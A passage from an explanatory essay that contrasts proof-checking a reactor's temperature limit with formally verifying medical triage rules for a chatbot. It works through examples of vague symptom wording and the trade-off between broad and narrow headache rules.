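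| Proof-checked | A limit, such as 160 °C | Exact meanings for "sudden", "severe" and "urgent" |
| Physics-based | A heat balance for the reactor | A model of the illness and of what the patient does next |

Suppose the reactor is at 150 °C and its model predicts that the temperature will overshoot any new setpoint by 2 to 5 degrees. If the setpoint is raised by 4 degrees, the predicted peak is at most 159 °C, so the software can approve the change. If it is raised by 6, the temperature could reach 161 °C, so the software rejects the change. The model may be wrong, but everyone can agree on what it has to predict, and the prediction can soon be checked with a thermometer.

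If a patient writes that a headache "came on pretty fast this morning", software checking a rule about sudden headaches has to turn this into something exact, such as "within one minute". *LeanSide* (2026) describes a similar problem with students' mathematical proofs, where software sometimes turned vague steps into stronger claims than the students meant. A chatbot could ask a follow-up question, but the patient may not remember. If the translation is wrong, the software can apply the rule correctly and still give dangerous advice.

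Even with complete information, somebody has to decide how cautious the rule should be. Suppose 10,000 people ask about headaches and 20 of them have a bleed around the brain. A broad rule sends 2,000 people to an emergency department and misses one bleed, while a narrow rule sends 300 and misses eight. The broad rule requires about 240 extra visits for each additional bleed it finds. Developers could prove that a program follows either rule, but the proof wouldn't help a health service choose between them. A plant's owner also has to decide how much risk to accept, but engineers can then turn that decision into a temperature limit.
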